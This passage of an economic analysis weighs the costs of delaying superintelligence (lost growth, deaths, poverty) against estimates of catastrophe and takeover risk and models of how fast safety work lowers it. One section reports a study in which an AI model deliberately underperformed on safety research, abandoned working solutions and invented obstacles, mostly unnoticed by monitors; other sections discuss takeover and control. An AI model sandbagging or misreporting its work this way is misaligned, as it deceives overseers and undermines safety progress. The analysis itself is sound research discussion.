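An extra $1,000 matters more to someone living on $2,000 a year than to someone living on $200,000. Economists represent this with a utility function, which assigns a level of welfare to each level of consumption. Under *logarithmic utility*, every 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so doubling a poor person's consumption is exactly as good as doubling a rich person's. A more general form adds a number for risk aversion, γ:

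*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here *c* is consumption and *ū* is a constant that sets the value of being alive relative to death, which has a utility of zero. The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1, where the formula becomes *ū* + log *c* and utility rises without limit as consumption grows. At γ = 2 the formula is *ū* − 1/*c*, which never exceeds *ū*.

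Estimating *ū* requires evidence about how people trade money against danger. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 100,000 annual chance of death for an extra $100 a year, they together receive $10 million for one expected death. That total is the *value of a statistical life*. Viscusi and Aldy stress that it measures what people will pay to lower their probability of dying, not the value of any particular person's life. It is therefore most reliable for small risks.

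Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from a value of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which gives $250,000 per life-year. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a life-year is worth roughly six years of consumption. If today's consumption is set at 1, *ū* has to be 6 under log utility and 7 under γ = 2 to match that figure. (Jones goes on to ask how large an extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.)

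This division by years is disputed. The economist James Broughel has objected that the US Environmental Protection Agency credits even short extensions of life with the full $10 million. The Regulatory Review's *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020) rejects his complaint, partly by pointing to the pay that workers receive for risk. The choice matters a good deal for a delay to AI, because most of the people who die during it are old. The death of someone with ten years left counts as $2.5 million if each year is valued separately, but $10 million if every life is valued equally.

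### What a year of lost growth costs

Suppose AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, which is Jones's figure for extremely capable AI. A one-year delay replaces one year of 10% growth with a year of 2% growth. After that, growth is 10% either way, so consumption stays about 8% lower than it would have been without the delay.

Under log utility, an 8% shortfall lowers welfare by 0.08 units in any year, however rich people have become. A life-year is worth 6 units, so each year of shortfall is equivalent to losing 0.08/6 = 0.013 life-years, or about five days. Over 40 years the loss adds up to 0.53 life-years per person, a little over six months.

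Under γ = 2, the loss in the first year is nearly as large. But at 10% growth people are more than seven times richer after 20 years, so an 8% shortfall then is equivalent to losing less than a day of life. The loss in year *t* is (e^0.08 − 1) × e^(−0.1*t*)/6, and the total over 40 years is 0.13 life-years, or about seven weeks.

The break-even rate is these losses divided by the loss from a catastrophe. A catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person, and because those years would have been richer than today's, they are worth 53 life-years at today's value under log utility and 45 under γ = 2. To make up for lost growth alone, a year of delay would therefore have to cut catastrophe risk by about 1.0 percentage point under log utility (0.53/53) and 0.29 points under γ = 2 (0.13/45). Dividing by 40 would give 1.3 and 0.32 points, which is too high because it leaves out the growth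 that extinction would also end.

Under log utility, then, it takes a larger reduction in catastrophe risk to justify the lost income than it took to justify all 63 million deaths under the simple rule. Counting only deaths leaves this loss out, which may be a reasonable moral choice but should be a deliberate one.

The value of a life-year matters almost as much as γ. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) uses a log utility function in which a year of healthy life is worth 2 units instead of 6, following Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Clancy worked. With that value, the same lost growth is equivalent to 1.6 life-years per person, and the break-even rate doubles to 2.0 points. Jones's figure is probably too high for a calculation about everybody, because it comes from Americans, who are rich and can afford to pay a lot for safety.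 Clancy applies his to a person on average world income.

Longer lives push the rate down, and if AI cures ageing, lost income hardly affects it. If AI also gave people 1,400 years of life, a catastrophe would destroy so much more that the lost growth would add only about 0.1 points to the rate under log utility, even on the absurd assumption that consumption grows at 10% throughout.

### How much growth AI might add

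Ten per cent is well inside the very wide range of published forecasts. Near the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He calculated this by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over by the cost saving on each. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in September 2025 that AI would raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055.

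At the other end, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth to rise towards 20–30% a year once machines can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that human labour has been the bottleneck because firms can't accumulate it as they do machines. If computers and robots can fully replace people, output can grow as fast as the stock of computing power, which has historically grown by 20–30% a year. They assume that energy and other hardware will not hold this back. They grant that after a new general-purpose technology is adopted, productivity can stay flat or fall for a long time before the gains arrive.

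These forecasts disagree less than they appear to, because Acemoglu's covers the automation of particular tasks over a decade, while Growiec and Prettner's covers machines that replace all human work. Superintelligence, if launched, would be much closer to the second case. But economic growth would still depend on factories, power lines and permits, so in the first decades it could be much slower than the growth of computing.

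The table applies the same method to different growth rates. It assumes 2% growth during the delay, 40 remaining years, and a life-year worth six years of consumption. The lowest row is close to the Penn Wharton projection.

| Growth with AI | Life-years lost per person, log utility | Life-years lost per person, γ = 2 | Break-even rate from lost growth, log utility | Break-even rate from lost growth, γ = 2 |
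|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.02 points | 0.01 points |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.43 points | 0.20 points |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.0 points | 0.29 points |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.8 points | 0.32 points |
| 30% | 1.9 | 0.15 | 2.3 points | 0.33 points |

Under log utility, switching from the sceptics' growth forecast to the optimists' makes the safety gain needed to justify a year's delay about a hundred times larger. Under γ = 2, the forecast hardly matters once growth is above 10%. Jones points out that with γ above 1, even infinite consumption brings only finite welfare. At γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise a person's welfare from 6 units a year to 7, so they would lose a sixth of a life-year if it came a year later, and the break-even rate could never exceed about 0.36 points.

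The table assumes that faster growth starts on the day of the launch. If it started ten years later, people with 40 years left would get only 30 years of it, and the loss at 10% growth under log utility would fall from 0.53 to 0.40 life-years. A lag matters more here than for medical treatments because a lost year of growth lowers people's incomes for the rest of their lives.

### From income to deaths

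A calculation that counts only deaths needs a different conversion, from income to life expectancy. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against national income per head and found that the curve rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. This *Preston curve* also shifts upwards over time, so people at a given income live longer in later decades, which Preston attributed to medical progress. He described the link between income and life expectancy only as an association, and much later work has tried to establish whether higher income causes longer lives.

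Pritchett and Summers (1996), in *Wealthier is Healthier*, estimated that in developing countries a 10% rise in income lowers infant and child mortality by 2 to 4% in the long run. On their figures, if incomes across the developing world had been 1% higher, as many as 33,000 infant deaths and 53,000 child deaths a year would have been prevented.

Their method had two parts. First, they compared changes within 58 countries over five-year periods between 1960 and 1985, instead of comparing rich countries with poor ones. This removes the effect of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its climate. Comparing income levels suggested that 10% more income goes with 7% lower infant mortality, while comparing changes gave about 2%.

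Second, they looked for factors that change a country's income without directly affecting its children's health. If mortality also falls when these factors raise income, better health is unlikely to be the cause of the higher income. They tried four of these *instruments*: swings in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports, the share of output it invests, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and distortions in its price level.

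The result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The case for causation rests on several instruments that are each weak but give estimates in the same direction. Pritchett and Summers had most confidence in export and import prices, but the estimate from those was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The investment share gave a clear result, a 3.5% fall in infant mortality for 10% more income. But a competent government might both raise investment and vaccinate children, in which case the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of vaccination to income. The black-market premium failed a statistical test, probably because it rises sharply during wars and unrest, which kill children directly.

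Lutz and Kebede (2018), in *Education and Health*, doubt that higher incomes cause longer lives. Using data from up to 174 countries between 1970 and 2015, they estimated the effects of income and adults' years of schooling together. After they controlled for fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes over time, income had no statistically significant effect on life expectancy or child mortality, while education had a large one. They suggest that schooling makes people both richer and healthier, which would largely explain the Preston curve.

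They may have overcorrected by holding education constant. Richer countries can build more schools and richer parents can keep their daughters in them, so this leaves out one of the ways in which income saves lives. There is historical support for their point that lives can lengthen without growth. According to *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022), the spread of medical knowledge kept life expectancy rising between 1920 and 1970, even though average incomes stagnated or fell in many countries for part of that time.

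About 4.9 million children under five die each year. If Pritchett and Summers's range is right, a delay that left incomes in poor countries 8% lower would raise child mortality by 1.6 to 3.2%, or about 80,000 to 160,000 more deaths a year at first. That number would shrink as 10% growth brought child mortality down, and the total over 40 years would be perhaps two to three million. Nearly all of those children have not been born yet, so someone who counts only people alive today would leave most of them out. The estimate also assumes that poor countries share fully in the growth, and if Lutz and Kebede are right, the true figure could be close to zero.

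### Deaths per dollar in rich countries

In rich countries the Preston curve is nearly flat, and researchers have instead asked how much money a society has to lose before one more person dies. The figure was meant for judging safety rules, since a rule that costs more than this for each life it saves causes more deaths than it prevents.

*Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) describes two ways to estimate how large a loss of income leads to one death. The direct way compares the death rates of people with different incomes, controlling for factors such as education and earlier health. US estimates made this way range from $8 million to $26 million per death. But sick people earn less, so part of the link between income and death rates comes from poor health lowering income. If researchers don't remove that part, they overstate how deadly a loss of income is, and their dollar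 figure is too low.

Broughel and Viscusi prefer an indirect method that uses no death rates. Americans spend around 10 cents of each additional dollar of income on health. (The range is 7.6 to 12.5 cents, based on a health share of 10.9 to 17.8% of income and an assumption that health spending rises 0.7% for each 1% rise in income.) Broughel and Viscusi value a statistical life at $9.4 million. If people buy health care up to the point where the last $9.4 million saves one life, a society has to lose about ten times that sum before its health spending falls by enough to cause one death, which gives a range of $75 million to $123 million per death. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) raised the range to $83 million to $134 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

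This method avoids the problem of sick people earning less, but only because it doesn't use observed deaths. The result depends on patients and insurers spending on health about as wisely as workers bargain over dangerous jobs, which seems optimistic. The method also leaves out safer cars, better food and other protective spending, and including those would lower the figure.

Direct evidence on whether windfalls reduce mortality is mixed. One study that Broughel and Viscusi review found that mortality fell by 2% in US counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened there. Another, of Swedish lottery winners, found no effect on adult deaths. A third compared Americans born just before and just after a change in pension rules, and found higher mortality in the group with the larger pensions. Broughel and Viscusi reply that income probably affects mortality slowly and mainly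 during childhood, and that most of these studies could not detect such effects.

In the example, the delay leaves consumption 8% lower, which across 340 million Americans comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. At one death per $108.5 million lost, that is about 10,000 additional deaths a year, in a country where about three million people die annually. The direct estimates give 42,000 to 136,000. Both figures should fall over time, because people value their safety more as they grow richer, and a richer society has to lose more money before anyone cuts back on something vital. In rich countries, most of the harm from lost growth comes from lower living standards, and only a small part comes from additional deaths.

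### Whether the poor would gain

Income matters most to the poorest people, but averages don't show how they are faring. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty to $3 a day, at 2021 prices and adjusted for what money buys in each country. By its estimates that year, about 800 million people lived below the line, roughly a tenth of the world's population, compared with about 2.3 billion in 1990. Economic growth caused most of the decline, above all in China and then in other parts of Asia. The decline has since slowed because a growing majority of the remaining extreme poor live in sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person has barely grown in many countries.

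This record is the best argument for counting lost growth as a serious harm. A year in which poor countries grow 8% less keeps many millions of people in poverty for longer. But that growth reached poor people mainly through farming, factory jobs and wages, and growth from AI may not. In Growiec and Prettner's account, people keep their jobs only as long as they cost less than machines, and the gains come from accumulating computers and robots, which people living on $3 a day don't own. Unless governments tax and share the proceeds, AI could make the world much richer while making poor people's labour worth less.

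Under log utility, the welfare gain from growth depends heavily on who receives the income. Suppose the richest tenth of people receive half of all income. If world income rises by 8% and everyone shares in proportion, average welfare rises by 0.077 units. If the richest tenth take the whole gain, their incomes rise by 16%, everyone else's stay the same, and average welfare rises by only 0.015 units, about a fifth as much. Applying average growth to an average person means assuming, without stating it, that everyone shares in proportion.

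Technology has also been slow to spread. Clancy found that average world income lagged that of the leading scientific countries by about 60 years, and life expectancy lagged by about 48. AI might spread faster, since software is cheap to copy and many poor people already have phones. But a robot factory or a reliable power grid would still take money that their governments lack.

Redistribution could also end extreme poverty. Giving each of the 800 million people the full $3 a day would take less than $900 billion a year, well under 1% of world output at the same prices, so the world already has the money. Blaming a delay for continuing poverty therefore requires a reason to think a richer world would be more willing to share than the present one.

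With *ū* = 7 and γ = 2, the welfare formula gives negative welfare to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, so it counts saving their life as a harm. This calibration error comes from fitting the curve to Americans and extending it to people who are far poorer. Log utility works better, because even for someone living on $3 a day, a year of life is still worth about 2.4 times the person's annual consumption. A global calculation with γ = 2 needs a new estimate of *ū* based on what people in poorer countries pay for safety.

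### Counting each death once

A calculation that includes both medicine and income can easily count the same death twice. For example, a child might die of pneumonia in a village without a clinic. A cheap AI-designed drug might have saved her, and so might a richer government that built a clinic. The medical count in the previous section included children like her whenever treatments were assumed to reach poor patients, so adding Pritchett and Summers's child deaths would count her again.

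Preston's curve offers a way to separate the effect of better medicine, which lifts the whole curve, from that of higher income, which moves a country along it. Clancy similarly credits half of the gains in life expectancy directly to science and half to economic growth. Because science causes about an eighth of growth in rich countries, he also credits it with an eighth of the growth half, which brings its total share to 50% + (12.5% × 50%), or about 56%. The even split is a guess, which Clancy calls a starting assumption, but dividing the gains this way keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole.

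Another, less obvious overlap arises when someone converts the entire 8% shortfall into life-years and then adds the 10,000 Americans who die because they spend less on health. The 8% already includes the money those people would have spent on health. If people divide their spending sensibly, the last dollar spent on health is worth the same to them as the last dollar spent on anything else, so the welfare figure already covers the loss whichever purchase they give up. Adding the deaths at $10 million each would inflate that figure by roughly a tenth.

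Growth forecasts can also include medical progress. Health care made up 17.8% of the US economy in 2015. If AI produces a cure for dementia and people pay for it, the sales appear in measured growth and the longer lives appear in the count of medical benefits.

It is safest to choose the unit first. A calculation in deaths should include income only through the deaths that poverty causes, excluding people the medical estimate already counts as saved. A calculation in life-years should use medicine to estimate how long people live and income to estimate how well they live, leaving out deaths caused by lower income.

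### Clancy's accounting for science

Clancy's study is the fullest published example of such an accounting, although it considers science in general rather than AI, and the danger it considers is engineered pandemics. He imagines stopping science for one year. Everyone eventually loses a year's worth of progress in income and health, but the world also enters a year later the period he calls the *time of perils*, when small groups can design viruses deadlier than any in nature. The pause therefore spares people one year of additional risk, much as delaying AI reduces the risk at launch.

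He introduces the method with the example of a child who is born just as the time of perils begins and will later have a child of her own. If she dies in the extra year of danger, both lifetimes are lost, so the expected loss, in lifetimes, is twice the added risk of death. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only her child receives them. A year of science lengthens life by about 0.26% and raises income by 0.25%, which is worth 0.125% of lifetime welfare when a life-year is worth 2 units. The benefit equals the expected loss when the added risk is half of 0.26% + 0.125%, or about 0.2% a year.

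The full model follows the whole world population. In it, a pause in science affects the average person only after 74 years, because discoveries take 20 years to become technologies and those take another 54 to spread, but engineered viruses could cross the world in weeks. Clancy also gives later years less weight, because he assumes a 2% chance each year that some upheaval, such as transformative AI, makes past trends useless as a guide. The break-even risk is about 0.15% a year, or 0.13% in a second version where medical progress slows and the number of births stays fixed.

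The estimated value of science differs far more between the two versions. In the first, an average dollar spent on science does 331 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, compared with 69 times in the second. Most of the difference comes from people in the distant future who exist only because earlier generations lived longer. The break-even risk is nearly the same in both versions, because changes to the model that reduce the benefits of science also reduce the benefits of pausing it. This is encouraging for calculations about AI, since nobody can reliably estimate its total benefits.

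Both break-even figures are well below the 0.77 points of the simplest AI calculation, because a year of ordinary science brings only small improvements.

Clancy then compares his threshold with forecasts from a tournament in which experts and *superforecasters* (people with strong records in short-term prediction) debated the dangers. He infers an added risk of death of 0.002% a year from the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.04% from the biosecurity experts'. Both are below the threshold, so his comparison favors continuing science. The case for continuing is stronger if the dangerous knowledge is already public, because a pause would give up the benefits without postponing the danger.

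Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything after the upheaval. Clancy calculates how much that future would have to be worth, in years of the present world's welfare, for a pause to be the better choice. The threshold is between about 100 and 500 years with the experts' extinction risk of 0.023% a year, and between about 19,000 and 91,000 years with the superforecasters' 0.00016%. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for another thousand years would therefore pause science if they accepted the experts' forecast, but not if they accepted the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and the two groups still differed about 140-fold on extinction after weeks of exchanging arguments.

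## Estimating how much risk a year of delay removes

For the losses counted so far, a year of delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by somewhere between a few hundredths of a percentage point and about two points. Nobody has measured how much a delay would lower that risk. For now, we assume that the delay lasts as long as planned and that safety researchers keep working throughout.

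A year of delay reduces risk by the risk at launch multiplied by the rate of safety progress, which is the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes. At a rate of 20% a year, a one-year delay lowers a 1% risk by 0.2 percentage points, which fails the simple rule, and a 50% risk by 10 points, which easily passes it.

If the risk shrinks at a constant rate, each year of delay also removes less risk than the one before. A 50% risk that shrinks by a fifth every year falls by 10 percentage points in the first year but only about 4 in the fifth.

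### Estimates of the risk at launch

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In one question, respondents estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that wording. Other wordings produced medians of up to 10%, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026).

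If a year of work removes a tenth of the risk, it lowers the median estimate of 5% by 0.5 percentage points and the mean estimate of 16.2% by 1.6 points, and only the second reduction exceeds the simple threshold. Expected deaths are proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean. But a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, and the respondents who gave them may not deserve equal trust.

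Critics doubt that the survey measures what researchers as a whole believe. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, objects that many of the questions take the existential-risk perspective for granted. He declined to take part, and only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited did. Those who worry about extinction may have been more willing to answer. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers what worries them most about AI, and existential threats were not the main concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* That result is still compatible with a 5% risk, because a person can worry most about a harm that is more likely but less severe.

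Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure the risk at launch. The question covers all future AI advances, so the answers already allow for the safety work respondents expect and for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adjusts for this. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk this century, which assumed serious efforts at prevention, and guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have carried a risk of about 50%.

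Forecasts with a deadline need a similar correction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. If he thought there was a 50% chance of a launch in that time, the risk at launch would be above 20%.

Neel Nanda has also given a higher number than the one Barnett borrowed from him. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him as seeing at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Barnett's ten-year pause started from a 2% risk. If the pause halved a 10% risk instead, it would save about 410 million expected lives but lead to 680 million deaths. It would still fail, but deaths would outnumber lives saved by less than two to one, compared with eight to one in his example. A five-year pause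 that halved the same 10% risk would pass.

Individual estimates go much further in both directions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to above 95% for Yudkowsky. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to Grace's question. The median was 10%, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

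### Takeover and extinction

Many of the highest estimates concern *takeover*, in which humans permanently lose control to AI systems but may survive. Paul Christiano's recent warnings are about takeover. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him warning of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He did not give a probability that everyone dies in either statement.

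The same is true of AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses a 75% chance of irreversible takeover as its example for development at full speed. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to say when a takeover has happened. An early marker would be that a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centres, and a late one would be that more than a billion people are dead.

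Survey results also mix extinction with other catastrophes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats 5% as a typical forecast for extinction and assumes 15% for wider catastrophes such as a permanent loss of control. But the 5% median in Grace's survey already covers severe disempowerment, so the surveyed researchers' figure for extinction alone may be lower.

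Using a takeover estimate in the break-even rule requires an estimate of how many people a takeover would kill. If it would kill a fraction *f* of humanity on average, each point of takeover risk counts as *f* points of catastrophe risk, and the break-even rate in takeover points is 0.77/*f*. One of Barnett's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that this adjustment might raise the break-even rate by a factor of about two, and thought a factor above three hard to defend. A year's delay would then have to cut takeover risk by about 1.5 points with a factor of two, or 2.3 with a factor of three.

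This conversion counts only deaths. If AI would otherwise have cured ageing, and the systems that took over withheld the cure, a survivor with 40 years left would lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life. Measured in life-years, such a takeover would be about 97% as bad as extinction.

### How fast safety work lowers the risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) lowers the risk by about one percentage point. If the risk starts at 50%, solving the problem would take about 50 years at that rate. The paper presents the yearly figure and the 50 years as results of a bottom-up and a top-down method, but each can be calculated by dividing the starting risk by the other, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

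A straight-line fall in risk also implies that safety progress speeds up, because each percentage point removed is a larger share of the risk that remains. One point is a fiftieth of the risk when the risk is 50%, but a tenth when it has fallen to 10%. The paper uses a straight line on the grounds that opposing effects should roughly balance. Researchers solve the easy problems first, which slows later progress, but their numbers grow, and their experiments become more relevant as the systems they study become more like the dangerous ones.

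The critic who discussed the death toll of a takeover was much more optimistic about a well-timed pause. He thought a slowdown of five years or less for the sake of safety could easily halve existential risk, because it would massively increase the total amount of safety work. Halving the risk over five years means removing about 13% of the remaining risk each year. Halving a 50% risk removes 25 percentage points, an average of five a year. Halving Barnett's 4% removes an average of 0.4 points a year, about half of what the simple rule requires.

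Barnett replied that he doubted even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, though he acknowledged that he had said little to justify this. His critic's factor of two was also an intuition rather than a calculation, so the exchange shows what the disagreement depends on but provides no evidence to settle it.

An example from the AI Futures Project implies that risk falls even faster. In it, a government caps each company's risk, outside assessors enforce the cap, and the chance of takeover falls from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A fall of about 35 percentage points for roughly a year of delay is far more than any version of the break-even rule requires.

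Time is only one cause of that fall. The assessors would also push companies to design safer systems, monitor them more closely and withdraw those that misbehave. Companies might be able to do some of this without any delay. The project says it is highly uncertain about these numbers and gives them as examples.

The rate also depends on how many people work on safety during the year and how much computing power they have. The plans in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) range from ten years of heavy safety investment under an international agreement to a small team with little computing power inside one company. A year under the first plan could include many times as much safety work as a year under the last.

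### When AI does part of the safety work

If AI systems can do safety research, a year of delay may reduce risk much more than past experience suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

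The experiment is evidence that AI can speed up work on well-defined problems. The failures had clear measures, so the agents could try many methods and keep those that scored well. But the experiment didn't measure how much of the catastrophe risk comes from such problems. Most of the danger from superintelligence may come from failures that nobody knows how to measure, and improvements in small models may not carry over to much stronger ones.

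OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) gives a reason to expect a year of delay to remove less risk. On matched coding tasks, the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

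If that gap applied to safety research in general, AI would do nearly 40% less of it than people would expect from its performance on other work. The concealment may be the worse problem, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and a laboratory that overestimates its safety progress may end a delay too early. But the gap might be easy to fix once developers know about it, though OpenAI had not found the exact cause.

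### The hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models danger as accumulating over a period rather than arriving in a single launch, and includes the rate of safety progress in the model. The period starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outdoes top human experts at virtually all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, so all the probabilities below are for takeover.

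Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a 1 − e^(−*H*) probability of catastrophe. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The AI Futures Project's 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

Part of the hazard comes from having a system of a given ability in use (*state hazard*), and part from moving to a stronger one (*step hazard*). A pause stops the steps but leaves the present system running. Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later hazard by the same proportion. Gan values a short pause, per month, as

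*v* = *mA* − *w*

where *A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is the rate at which a month of research reduces it, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. Pausing lowers the risk when *mA* is larger than *w*.

At the start of the period, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.00235. Gan sets *m* at 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The value of a month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Over a 12-month pause, the hazard of standing still shrinks and each further month of research removes less because less remains, so the pause is worth about 7.5 times the initial monthly value. It lowers the total hazard by 0.875 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

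Gan chose *m* to reproduce the AI Futures Project's example, attributing the whole improvement to a year of ordinary safety research, so the 40% is an assumption rather than a finding. The model is more useful for showing what follows if that rate is wrong. With *A* and *w* as above, a pause at the start lowers the risk as long as a year of research removes more than about 2% of the later hazard. At a tenth of Gan's rate, the 12-month pause would still cut the probability by about three percentage points. If Barnett is right and research achieves almost nothing, the pause would raise the probability by about 0.7 percentage points, and the deaths during the delay would be an additional loss.

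The risk after a one-year pause depends heavily on how companies use their computers during it. The 40% result assumes that safety research keeps its usual 5% of computing power. If companies move the computing power they had used for capabilities research into safety, knowledge grows about twice as fast and the risk falls to 15%. If they use all their computing power to serve customers, knowledge grows half as fast, and the same formula gives a risk of about 57%. The pause therefore removes 35, 60 or 18 percentage points of risk in these three cases.

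The balance changes as AI advances. Three quarters of the hazard in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months, when the systems are strongest. By about month 16, a pause with ordinary safety research does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. (Other ways in which a pause can raise the risk are outside this formula.)

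An early pause is best only if its lessons still apply to later systems. Suppose that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer helps by the end. A 12-month pause then works best at month 9, when it lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Bostrom's assumption that safety progress is fastest just after AI becomes available also favours waiting until there is a system to study.

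Gan also asks whether a government could promise both a low monthly risk and a short delay. He assumes a risk ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and a limit of 12 months' delay at every stage. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the combined ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If every computer worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted rate, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. Researchers would have 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of delay, so the two promises are incompatible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

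Keeping both promises in practice requires more productive safety research, because some computers have to develop the AI. Gan's main policy spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the normal path of development with all spare computing power going to safety. It works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, an 8% risk remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody knows yet whether productivity is above these limits, because no one has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

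### What each estimate implies for a one-year delay

The table combines different starting risks with the rates of progress above. It assumes the catastrophe kills everyone, so an estimate of takeover risk needs to be scaled down before it is used here. The last column applies Gan's fitted rate to an early pause with ordinary safety research, with the level of hazard adjusted to match each starting risk.

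| Catastrophe risk without the delay | Points gained if a year removes 2% of the risk | Points gained if the risk halves in five years | Points gained at Gan's fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 4% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 6.5 | 27 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 9.7 | 35 |

Under the simple rule, a one-year delay breaks even at a starting risk of about 38% if the year removes 2% of the risk, about 6% if the risk halves in five years, and 1.2% at Gan's rate. These figures assume that a year's delay causes 63 million deaths. With the middle estimate of 15 million, they fall to about 9%, 1.5% and 0.3%. Leaving out people whom the launch would have killed anyway lowers the 38% figure to about 28% but hardly changes the others.

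Barnett's 4% falls between these results. With the larger death count, he is right to reject a one-year delay unless progress is considerably faster than his critic estimates, but the critic's rate is enough to justify the delay if the smaller count is used.

The extreme corners of the table are probably less likely than the rest. People who think superintelligence is very dangerous usually think so because they find the safety problem hard, which is also a reason to expect slow progress. Someone who puts the risk at 75% and progress at 2% a year expects a year's delay to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points, while someone who puts the risk at 4% but accepts Gan's rate expects it to fall by 2.5. The second person therefore has more reason to wait a year, despite being far less worried about AI.

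## Calculating how long to wait

A one-year delay can be worthwhile even when a ten-year delay is not, because each further year usually removes less risk than the one before. The best time to launch is when the reduction in risk from another year of safety work would no longer outweigh the deaths caused by waiting. Bostrom's 2026 paper calculates this date for people alive today, starting from the simpler choice between launching now and never launching.

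### Now or never

On life expectancy alone, launching now beats never launching at any catastrophe risk below 97% if AI gives people 1,400 years, and below 33% if it adds only 20. Bostrom also allows for life after the launch being better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the mortality hazards before and after the launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life. Launching now then gives people more quality-adjusted life than never launching if

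*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

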